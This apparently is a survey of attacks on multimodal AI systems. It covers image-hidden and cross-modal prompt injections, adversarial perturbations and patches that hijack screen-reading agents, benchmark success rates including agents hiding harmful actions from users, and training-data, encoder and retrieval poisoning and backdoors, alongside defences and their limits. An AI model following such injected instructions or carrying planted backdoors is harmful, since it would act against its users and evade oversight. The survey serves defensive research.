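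Neither a user who looks at the original picture nor a filter that scans it finds the text. Google's Vertex AI Studio made the problem worse for users by showing them the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing the user what the model receives after any change. A preview is easy to add, but it doesn't protect an agent that collects images without a user watching. The company considers it a stronger defence to require the user's approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call, which limits the damage however the text got there.

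### An instruction divided between modalities

An attacker can also split an instruction so that neither part looks harmful. Suppose a slide in a video shows the attacker's email address labelled "project archive", and the speaker asks for the week's notes to be sent to the archive. Filters that check the slide and the transcript separately would find only an address and an ordinary office request. But the model is built to connect images and speech, so it may send the notes to the attacker.

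The attacker must control two inputs that the system processes together, but a single video or illustrated web page provides both. McHugh and colleagues describe a related attack in which an instruction in one modality becomes active only when the system translates it into another.

Published success rates for instructions divided across inputs are hard to find, so the argument for taking them seriously is based mainly on how the filters work. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) offers some support from text-only research, showing that filters that judge each session alone miss attacks spread over several sessions. Attackers have little reason to divide their instructions until filters on single inputs get better at stopping undivided ones.

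### How conversion to text hides the source

Converting media to text can make an attacker's words seem more trustworthy than they are. Suppose the assistant runs text recognition on the poster, and the software pastes the result into the prompt beside the user's own sentence. The assistant then saves a note: "Add this address to concert invitations." A week later, it treats the note as its own, because nothing in the text shows that the instruction came from a stranger's poster.

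Converting speech to text can give a stranger the user's authority. If a product transcribes everything its microphone picks up and treats the transcript as the user's request, a guest can instruct the model with the same authority as the owner.

A provenance label, which records where data came from and how far the system should trust it, can prevent this loss. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes a prototype that attaches these labels to pieces of text and regions of images, and passes them along with messages between agents. A tool can then reject calls that are based on untrusted content. In the paper's tests, the measured influence of untrusted content on the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

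Trust labels are easy to keep on text until a model rewrites it. When a summary combines the user's request with the poster's small print, the safe rule is to give the whole summary the poster's lower level of trust. But after a few rounds of summarising, almost everything in the assistant's notes may count as untrusted, and the label would no longer help the system decide which text to trust.

### How often attacks on screen-reading agents succeed

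*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents against malicious instructions shown on screen in versions of five services: Amazon, Booking, the BBC, a messenger and email. It reports attempted and completed attacks separately, averaged over three runs. With control of a whole computer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 4.44% of the attacks on the Amazon pages, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, completed 31.67%. On the BBC pages, the rates were 0% and 16.67%.

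Agents working through a browser did worse. They typically tried to carry out every attack in the Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, and more than half of those in messages and emails.

These models are old, but comparing them is still instructive because the newer one was much easier to hijack. McHugh and colleagues report a similar pattern from an earlier text benchmark, in which more capable models followed injected instructions more often. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow injected ones, unless its developer trains it not to.

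The measured success rate of an attack can depend as much on how success is defined as on the model. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested computed image patches and reported success rates of 84.5%, 47.0% and 20.3% for the same 600 cases, depending on the criterion. The lowest rate counts only attacks that worked from end to end. *MIRAGE* measures success when the agent chooses its action, which must match the exact action and element the attacker intended, such as a click on the "Purchase" button. A buyer needs the end-to-end rate to know whether money would leave the account, but a developer looking for weaknesses early may learn more from the higher rates.

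Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, set a stricter criterion in a public competition, where an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, some of which involved computer-use agents. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. If an agent had sent away private files but told the user, the attack would have counted as a failure, so the share of attempts that did some harm may well have been higher.

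Some test sets are designed for agents that operate phones. *Hijacking JARVIS* contains more than 3,000 scenarios, including 58 tasks in a phone emulator and a collection based on 210 screenshots from 14 popular apps. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) inserts hostile events while an agent is using an emulated Android phone. A language model then reviews the agent's actions and screenshots to find where it failed, for instance in perception or in reasoning. This helps developers choose a fix, since an agent that misread a fake dialog box needs a different one from an agent that read it correctly and obeyed.

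### What developers publish

Developers report the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the cards available in spring 2026 and found that the tests had little in common. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. OpenAI tested only GPT-5.5's connections to other services, using known attacks, and reported a single score. Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used a public set of 97 agent tasks.

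The table gives the most useful figures for agents that read screens or web pages, and two newer results for comparison. Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 figures, and VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which cites the system card. The last two rows come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

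| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | Single attacks, with 100 attempts allowed per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-reading agent | Success by the first attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-reading agent | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
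| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Success within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | Success within 15 attempts | 94.3% |

The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 count different things, so comparing them directly doesn't show a dramatic decline. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic divided successful attacks by all attacks, using about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure. A rate of 1.4% therefore means about 30 to 45 successful attacks, which could all have happened in one badly protected environment or been spread across thirty.

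Against Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance, 25 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks were probably much easier to attack than others. If the attacker hasn't tested the poster, the single-attempt rate is roughly the risk to each person who photographs it. If the attacker tests 200 versions at home and prints the best one, the higher rate is more relevant.

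Opus 5's 0% is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove the attack is impossible. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce no successes. Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so their success rate could be higher. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company building its own agent on the same model may not have the same protection.

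Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids one weakness of developers' tests because an outside company runs it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, at least when buyers add no protection of their own.

A buyer can still learn little from these rates about individual modalities, because developers report results by setting, such as browser or coding, and a browser agent may read a page as text, a screenshot or both. A low overall rate could therefore hide a much higher rate for text in images. None of the figures in the table covers speech.

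### What filters and training achieve

The obvious way to fix text filters is to extract the text from images first. The prototype by Syed and colleagues does this with text recognition, reads the metadata, and looks for visual anomalies. It then blurs only the suspicious regions. The team reports 94% detection, compared with 52% for keyword filtering and 66% for a model with additional safety training. They call the 94% both a detection rate, which covers only attacks, and an accuracy, which also includes harmless inputs, so we can't tell from it how often the prototype raises a false alarm.

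False alarms matter because ordinary pictures often contain instructions, such as those on street signs, recipes and tax forms. Suppose an assistant processes 1,000 pictures a day, one of which is an attack, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would raise about ten false alarms for every real attack, and users would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

Even when a filter correctly flags an attack, discarding the flagged content can keep the agent from finishing its task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of text-only agents by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. One filter, PromptGuard, discards any email or document it flags, including the information the agent needed. It blocked most attacks in one test, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the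 users' tasks. Discarding the whole poster would likewise lose the date of the concert, which is a good reason to blur one region instead.

Filters also miss attacks when the model can read text that they can't. For example, text recognition software may skip handwriting or faint print that the model makes out. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that attackers can change the script, the word boundaries or the language without changing the meaning. To catch text that appears when an image is resized, the filter has to run on the smaller image that the model receives.

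The main alternative is to train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request takes priority over anything in a web page or a picture. Developers often do this by collecting successful attacks and retraining the model on them. The study described in the Help Net Security article compared two automated tools for finding such attacks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, yet the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In the worst case, new attacks on that model succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model.

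The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think it arose because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If they are right, thousands of typed attacks may do little to prepare a model for one delivered in a photograph.

Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries still got through on up to 10% of the difficult tasks. The agent finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before the training, so the training didn't make it overcautious. Checking the action should help whether the instruction arrives as text, image or sound, although these experiments didn't test images or sound.

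OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker. One reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), is that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much.

Cross-modal consistency checks compare versions of the same content. For the resizing attack, software could run text recognition before and after shrinking the image and raise an alarm if new words appear. Words that disappear are normal, since small print becomes unreadable. For a video, software could compare the supplied transcript with a new transcription of the audio. This check would probably raise more false alarms, because automatic transcription makes mistakes and creators edit their captions. Published measurements of either check seem to be lacking. Neither would detect the divided instruction in the office video, because the slide and the speech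 don't contradict each other.

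## How do small computed changes to an image or sound mislead a model?

An attacker who has a copy of all or part of a model can compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image or sound that pushes the model towards a chosen output. The perturbation contains nothing that a person could read or hear. Perturbed images can work every time on the models used to compute them. They can often make closed commercial models describe a picture wrongly, but there is little evidence that they can make those models carry out a precise instruction.

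### The optimisation problem

Suppose the poster advertises a concert on Friday, and an attacker wants the assistant to answer "Saturday" when the user asks for the day. The attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

minimise −log P(y | x + d, q), subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ e

- x is the original image, as a long list of numbers that give the red, green and blue values of each pixel.
- d is the change, a list of the same length with the amount to add to each number. (In the earlier formula F(p‖d), d stood for data.)
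- q is the text that accompanies the image, here the user's question.
- y is the output that the attacker wants, here "Saturday".
- P(y | x + d, q) is the probability that the model outputs y when it receives the altered image and the question. Its negative logarithm is small when the probability is high, so minimising it makes y likely.
- ‖d‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list, and e is the limit on it.

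To find d, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each colour value's effect on the probability of y. Developers use gradients to train models, keeping the data fixed and adjusting the model. The attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current version of the image.
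2. Move every colour value slightly in the direction that makes y more likely.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than e from the original or left the valid range.

A picture of 448 by 448 pixels has 602,112 colour values. Changing one of them slightly has little effect, but an attacker can change each one in the direction that helps the attack, and the effects add up.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the limit e is 16, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Many papers divide by 255 and write this limit as 16/255. The studies below that state a limit use 16, 25 or 32 levels. The limit only approximates what people notice, since a change of 16 levels may show as faint grain in a clear sky but be invisible in a picture of a crowd.

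### Why pixels and sound samples are easier to change than words

An attacker can raise a colour value in an image by one level, but text allows no change that small, because a model's vocabulary has nothing between "Friday" and "Saturday". With text, the gradient only suggests which tokens might be worth swapping, and the attacker has to try the swaps. *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) points out that the resulting strings also tend to be gibberish, which people can easily spot.

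An attacker can alter sound as easily as pixels. The eight-second voice note from the poster example is 128,000 numbers, and the attacker can compute gradients through the spectrogram back to each of them. An early study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) used both images and sounds to inject instructions. According to Shayegani and colleagues, attackers using this method choose the text they want the model to output and then adjust the input to produce it, which requires access to the complete model.

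Success rates for images don't carry over to sound, because the conditions differ. A limit on how much each sample can change is a poor measure of what people hear, because loud music can hide a change that would be an obvious hiss in a quiet room. An attacker who uploads a file controls every sample, whereas a sound from a loudspeaker reaches the microphone with echo and background noise. The attacker also often doesn't know what the user will say, a difficulty addressed by the 2026 study of auditory prompt injection mentioned earlier.

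### Moving a picture close to a text

Attackers don't always need the whole model. Many open models use a public encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. An attacker can therefore choose a text, compute its vector t, and look for the change d to an image x that minimises ‖E(x + d) − t‖₂, the straight-line distance between the two vectors, where E is the image encoder. If this distance gets close to zero, the language model receives almost the same vector as it would for the chosen text, whatever the picture looks like to people.

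In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, altering an image to move it towards a target in CLIP's embedding space worked badly when the target was a text. CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of that space, which is known as the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image forced towards the text region no longer resembles any real picture to the model. The method worked much better when the target was itself an image showing a forbidden object, the written word for it, or both.

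One attack splits a forbidden request between a vague typed question about how to make "these stuff" and a harmless-looking image that supplies the subject. Computing an image took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor in Google Colab and required access only to the model's image encoder. The test covered two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, with 6,400 queries across eight categories of prohibited content, and three people judged the answers. Images computed to match the encoding of a picture of an object with its written name succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Those computed to match the encoding of text succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models.

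LLaMA-Adapter V2 probably did better because it is worse at interpreting images, as the researchers note, so its lower rate doesn't mean it is safer. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and the attackers had the same encoder as their targets. The paper's algorithm sets no fixed limit on pixel changes and runs until the vectors are close enough.

### CrossInject and attacks through several inputs

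Attackers who don't have the target's encoder can compute the change on a surrogate, another model that they can run. If the changed image also misleads the target, the attack transfers. Attacks can transfer because models trained on similar pictures learn to respond to similar features. Using several surrogates at once usually helps, since a change that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

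*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes CrossInject, an attack that uses four public encoders and changes each pixel by at most 16 levels. To get around the modality gap between text and images, an image generator draws the instruction as a target picture. For a request to polish some writing, this picture showed a person doing that in an empty room. The attacker also puts the instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads, and adds computed text to the user's command.

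The attacker could send inputs to the agent and knew its rough purpose, but had no access to its model. One test agent wrote recipes from photos of ingredients, and the other wrote poems about landscapes. Each ran on either Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-vision. The injected tasks were harmless but outside the agents' roles, such as editing text or judging whether a review was positive. Each dataset supplied 100 items. Success rates ranged from 8.3% to 97.0%.

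The altered image accounts for only part of these success rates. In the four set-ups where Wang and colleagues removed the image change and kept everything else, the attack still succeeded 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 84% to 97% with the altered image. A comparison attack that used only a perturbed image had a 0% success rate throughout. In these tests, the altered image made a text injection succeed more often. The attacker must also be able to change the user's own command, which someone who only prints a poster can't do.

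Blurring the picture, an obvious defence, lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The team also put a patch on a stop sign in front of a small commercial robot car. The car ignored the sign in 4 of 10 runs with an injected text command alone, and in 9 of 10 with both the command and the patch. The difference is large, but ten runs are too few to estimate either rate well.

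### Image patches that hijack screen-reading agents

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, showed that an image alone can hijack an agent if the attacker has the model. They attacked agents that use Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models to operate a Windows computer from screenshots. The attacker alters one part of the screen, such as the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. In the desktop version, the altered patch measured 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, about a seventh of the screenshot.

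The target output y was one of two complete short programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. One opened a pornographic website and the other filled the computer's memory. When the model produced the program, the agent's software ran it as it would any other action. Software shrinks the screenshot, so the attackers had to include an approximation of the resizing in their calculation.

A patch computed for one task and one screenshot failed on every new screenshot. The team therefore computed patches for all combinations of 12 tasks and 12 screenshots, and tested them on 12 other tasks and screenshots. The table shows the results at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

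| Test condition | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and screenshots used to compute the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New tasks and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| New tasks and screenshots, and different software for labelling buttons and text | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| A model not used to compute the patch | 0% | 0% |

For the last row, Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch on three Llama models and tried it on a fourth from the same family. The patch failed completely, even though one of the three was the fourth model with extra training to follow instructions. Such attacks are therefore a more realistic threat to a company that runs an agent on a widely used open model than to one whose model attackers can't download.

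The researchers argue that low success rates could still matter. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a patch that worked on one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. A hijacked agent might also repost the image and spread it further, though they didn't test this. The argument holds for an attacker who doesn't care whose computer they hijack, but such a low success rate is of little use to one who wants a particular person's files.

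### Do these images work on closed models?

The evidence on transfer looks contradictory until one separates three aims: a jailbreak, a chosen action and a wrong description.

The largest negative result for jailbreaks is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which covered more than 40 models. The researchers looked for universal images, which would make a model answer many different harmful requests, and found none that transferred broadly. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started out identical and differed only in some later training. It failed when the developers had connected the encoder to the language model through a different training procedure, which suggests that sharing an encoder isn't enough for an image to transfer.

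*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports partial success in attacking three closed models with images computed on the open model Qwen-VL, with changes limited to 32 levels. Averaged over four sets of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate for Gemini ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% depending on the requests. The comparison doesn't include the same requests with unaltered images, and the models may have answered some of them anyway. All three models are now old.

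Attacks that cause wrong descriptions transfer much better between models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their developers have since released newer ones. Their attack, VISTA, first finds the parts of a picture that matter most to its description by covering different regions, asking a model to describe what is left, and measuring how much the answer changes. It then concentrates the perturbation on those parts, using gradients from several open models.

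Up to 97% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could query the target model, and up to 93% succeeded when the attacker queried only an open model and never contacted the target. Both figures are best cases, so typical rates may be lower. The average change to the image was small, since the reported image quality corresponds to a typical difference of less than about 8 levels per colour value.

An attack counted as successful if the model described the attacker's chosen content instead of the real picture. A false description probably transfers between models more easily than an instruction, because many encoders recognise the same objects, while a 33-token program depends on how one language model reacts. A false description can still do harm, for example if an insurer's system describes an undamaged car as wrecked or a moderation system passes a prohibited picture as a landscape. The results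 don't show that an attacker can change one small detail, such as the day on the poster, and leave the rest of the description intact.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A system that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. A robustness certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer for a given input, however the attacker computes the change.

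One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change by an attacker shifts all the noisy copies slightly, but the shifted copies still look much like the original ones, so only a limited share of the votes can change. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than the radius R:

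R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise. pA is the probability of the most common answer on noisy copies, and pB is the probability of the second most common. F is the inverse normal distribution function. For example, F(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Software estimates pA and pB from a sample, so it uses a low estimate for pA and a high one for pB, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

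Suppose a small classifier reads the day on the poster. Colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the noise level is 0.5. If the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "Friday" and 10% "Saturday", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

This radius limits ‖d‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas the attacks above limit the largest single change. If the change is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows less than half a level per colour value. Changing every value by CrossInject's 16 levels gives a ‖d‖₂ of about 24, nearly 40 times the certified radius.

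More noise can increase the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the picture. Noise of 0.5 is already about 128 pixel levels, enough to make small print unreadable.

The certificate doesn't cover a sticker, a line of small print or a million-pixel patch on a screen, because turning even one black pixel white gives a ‖d‖₂ of about 1.73, which already exceeds 0.64. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the model already follows an instruction printed on the original poster, smoothing may certify that it will keep doing so.

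Smoothing is also hard to apply to open-ended answers, because it needs a fixed list of answers to count votes. A thousand noisy copies of a photo may produce a thousand differently worded descriptions. Software could group descriptions with the same meaning, but then the guarantee depends on the grouping. A certificate is more practical for a component with few possible answers, such as a filter that either passes or blocks an image.

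### Detecting perturbed inputs

Another approach lets the model process the input and looks for signs of an attack. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, FlowGuard, based on the idea that a harmless picture and question usually fit together, while an attack disturbs how the model combines them.

FlowGuard runs the model three times: on the question alone, on the image with a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and on both together. Each time, it records the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. It then computes four numbers from them. Two measure how far the combined prediction departs from the text-only and image-only predictions, and the third measures how well those two agree. The fourth measures whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain:

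S = (H(text) + H(image))/2 − H(both)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so S is positive when the picture and the question together leave the model less uncertain. In one experiment, S was +0.42 for harmless inputs and −0.31 under attack. A standard algorithm for finding outliers learns the pattern of the four numbers from 10,000 harmless pairs of images and questions, without needing examples of attacks, and flags inputs whose numbers don't fit it.

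On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with one set of harmful requests, the FlowGuard detector reduced the success rate of a pixel-based jailbreak from 51.0% to 6.1%, and that of *Jailbreak in Pieces* from 87.0% to 8.4%. With FlowGuard in place, no attack in the main tests succeeded more than 14.2% of the time. The detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and took about 1.3 seconds per input.

Yeon and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In one, the attacker computed an image meant to cause a jailbreak while keeping the four numbers looking normal. No version both succeeded often and looked harmless. In another, the attacker altered the text and image so that both pushed the model towards the same opening words. This attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it. These results are encouraging, but other researchers may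 find stronger attacks.

The detector needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, which many commercial services don't reveal. A partial list can be enough. When the detector used only the most likely tokens from GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average. The detector handles one image and one exchange at a time, and it works less well against text-only attacks. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter that checks content against a list of hazards, did better on those.

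The tests covered harmful answers, so they don't show whether FlowGuard would catch a VISTA image that causes a wrong description. It may well miss one, because when the user asks for a description, the image-only run and the combined run are practically the same, and the altered image misleads the model equally in both.

Aichberger and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a separate module that would receive only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the image. If the user had asked for a three-hour timer and the agent tried to open a command window, the module could stop it. It would be less useful for the altered poster, because the user did ask for a calendar entry and the module couldn't detect that Saturday was the wrong day.

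## How are multimodal training data poisoned, and can it be detected?

Data poisoning can work with very few false examples. In experiments on captioned pictures, poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, and three false picture-caption pairs among three million sometimes made a model misread one chosen picture. Developers can check fairly easily whether someone has swapped a file since its publication. Examples that were false from the start are harder to find, and how well filters and trigger searches work depends heavily on the type of attack.

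### How a false caption changes a model

CLIP and similar encoders learn from pictures and captions that software collects from the web, mostly without human review. During training, software takes a batch of pairs, computes a vector for every picture and every caption, and compares each picture with all the captions in the batch. It then adjusts the encoders to make this quantity smaller for each picture i:

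−log( exp(s(i,i)/T) / Σk exp(s(i,k)/T) )

- s(i,k) is the similarity between the vectors of picture i and caption k, so s(i,i) compares the picture with its own caption.
- Σk adds up the terms for all the captions in the batch.
- T is a temperature, which controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

The quantity falls as the picture moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. A second term does the same for each caption.

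This calculation doesn't test whether a caption is true. If a photo of a dog has the caption "a kid playing with a basketball", training pulls the two together like any other pair. Thousands of correctly captioned photos outweigh the error for dogs in general, but very little outweighs it for that particular photo or for an odd pattern that appears nowhere else in the data.

Training can bring a false pair together by moving either the picture's vector or the caption's, but only moving the picture's vector helps an attacker who wants the picture misread. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) therefore pairs the same picture with many different captions that mention the wrong object, because moving one picture's vector is simpler than moving the vectors of dozens of captions.

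Targeted poisoning changes how a model labels one picture that the attacker knows in advance. One experiment tested this using Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of three million image-caption pairs, and a model that labels a picture by choosing the closest of 1,000 object descriptions. With three false pairs in the training data, the model gave the picture the attacker's label 40% of the time.

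A backdoor instead has to work on any picture that contains the trigger, so the attacker puts the same trigger on many different pictures. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner. When they poisoned 0.01% of the data, about 300 pairs, the models gave pictures with the checkerboard the chosen label half the time. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

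### Buying part of a public dataset

These experiments assumed that an attacker could get false pairs into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed a cheap way to do it. Many public image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, partly to save space and partly for copyright reasons, so each user has to download the pictures separately. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, somebody else can register it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

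"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying domains for $60 a year at 2023 prices. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose pictures already have captions mentioning the target object.

To test the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy. This changed the label of a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as pornographic or otherwise unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker could use this to get a rival's logo or a politician's portrait blocked.

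The researchers also registered a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack, though they searched only two datasets. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who had replaced every picture with an advert.

### Does a bigger dataset dilute the poison?

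Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a text model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Researchers had previously described poisoning as a share of the data, which suggested that larger datasets would be harder to attack. The team trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

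A hundred such documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model learned this even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

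Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a more complex one may need more poisoned examples. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

It is unclear whether a constant number would also be enough for captioned pictures. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, 3 false pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. The larger dataset seems to have diluted the attack somewhat, but the two datasets also differed in content, which may account for some of the difference.

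### Fine-tuning data for vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, are usually fine-tuned on examples of questions about pictures. According to *ProjLens* (2026), providers often get these examples by crawling the web or paying outside firms to label pictures. An attacker can then put a trigger in a few of the pictures and pair them with the answer the attacker wants. In the scenario of *CBV* (2026), an attacker who knows nothing about developers' models publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and waits for developers to download it.

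Early backdoors mostly used a visible patch and one fixed output. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) instead uses ordinary concepts in natural photographs as triggers, so an inspector has no added patch to look for. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a backdoor whose output the attacker can choose after training. The poisoned data contained many different triggers and captions, and the model learned a general rule that triggers determine captions. The attacker could later compute a new trigger for a caption that was never in the poisoned data. Several classical defences failed to stop this attack.

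Some attacks on fine-tuning data work in far fewer cases than their reported success rates suggest. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retested Shadowcast, an attack that tries to make a model describe one thing as another. It succeeded 86% of the time when the poisoned and test pictures all showed golden retrievers, but 3.4% of the time when the poisoned pictures showed random subjects.

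### Poisoned encoders

An encoder is expensive to train, so many developers download a public one and leave it unchanged while they train the rest of the system. If the encoder has a backdoor, every system built on it can inherit the backdoor, even if the system developer's own data are clean.

Liu and Zhang demonstrated this with an attack called BadVision. The trigger was a computed perturbation that changed each colour value by at most 8 levels, and the same one worked on any picture. They retrained two public encoders on 5,000 pictures with three aims. The encoder should give a picture with the trigger nearly the same vectors as a target picture, such as a cat on a carpet. It should give pictures without the trigger their usual vectors. It should also ignore other computed perturbations, so that a search for triggers finds nothing unusual.

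Two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, then described the target instead of the real picture in 98% to 100% of tests. The backdoored encoder for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA also worked in the 13-billion version with no further training. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight standard tests fell by only 1.4 points on average.

This attacker alters the encoder directly, which the EU's AI Act would count as model poisoning. Poisoning only the captions gave much weaker control. When Liu and Zhang tried two earlier caption-poisoning attacks, the encoder's detailed output became only about 0.03 more similar to the target, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. A false caption can attach the wrong label to a picture, but it doesn't seem to give an attacker control over a whole scene.

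### Poisoned retrieval stores

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents and pictures for the entries closest to the user's question, then gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can add an entry to the store can attack the system without waiting for anyone to train a model.

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked such stores using only pictures, leaving all captions and other text unchanged. In stores of 30,000 entries, 40% to 65% of the attacks changed the final answer. The attack also worked more than 60% of the time, on average, on questions that the models could answer correctly without looking anything up. The models apparently relied on the false picture more than on what they had learned.

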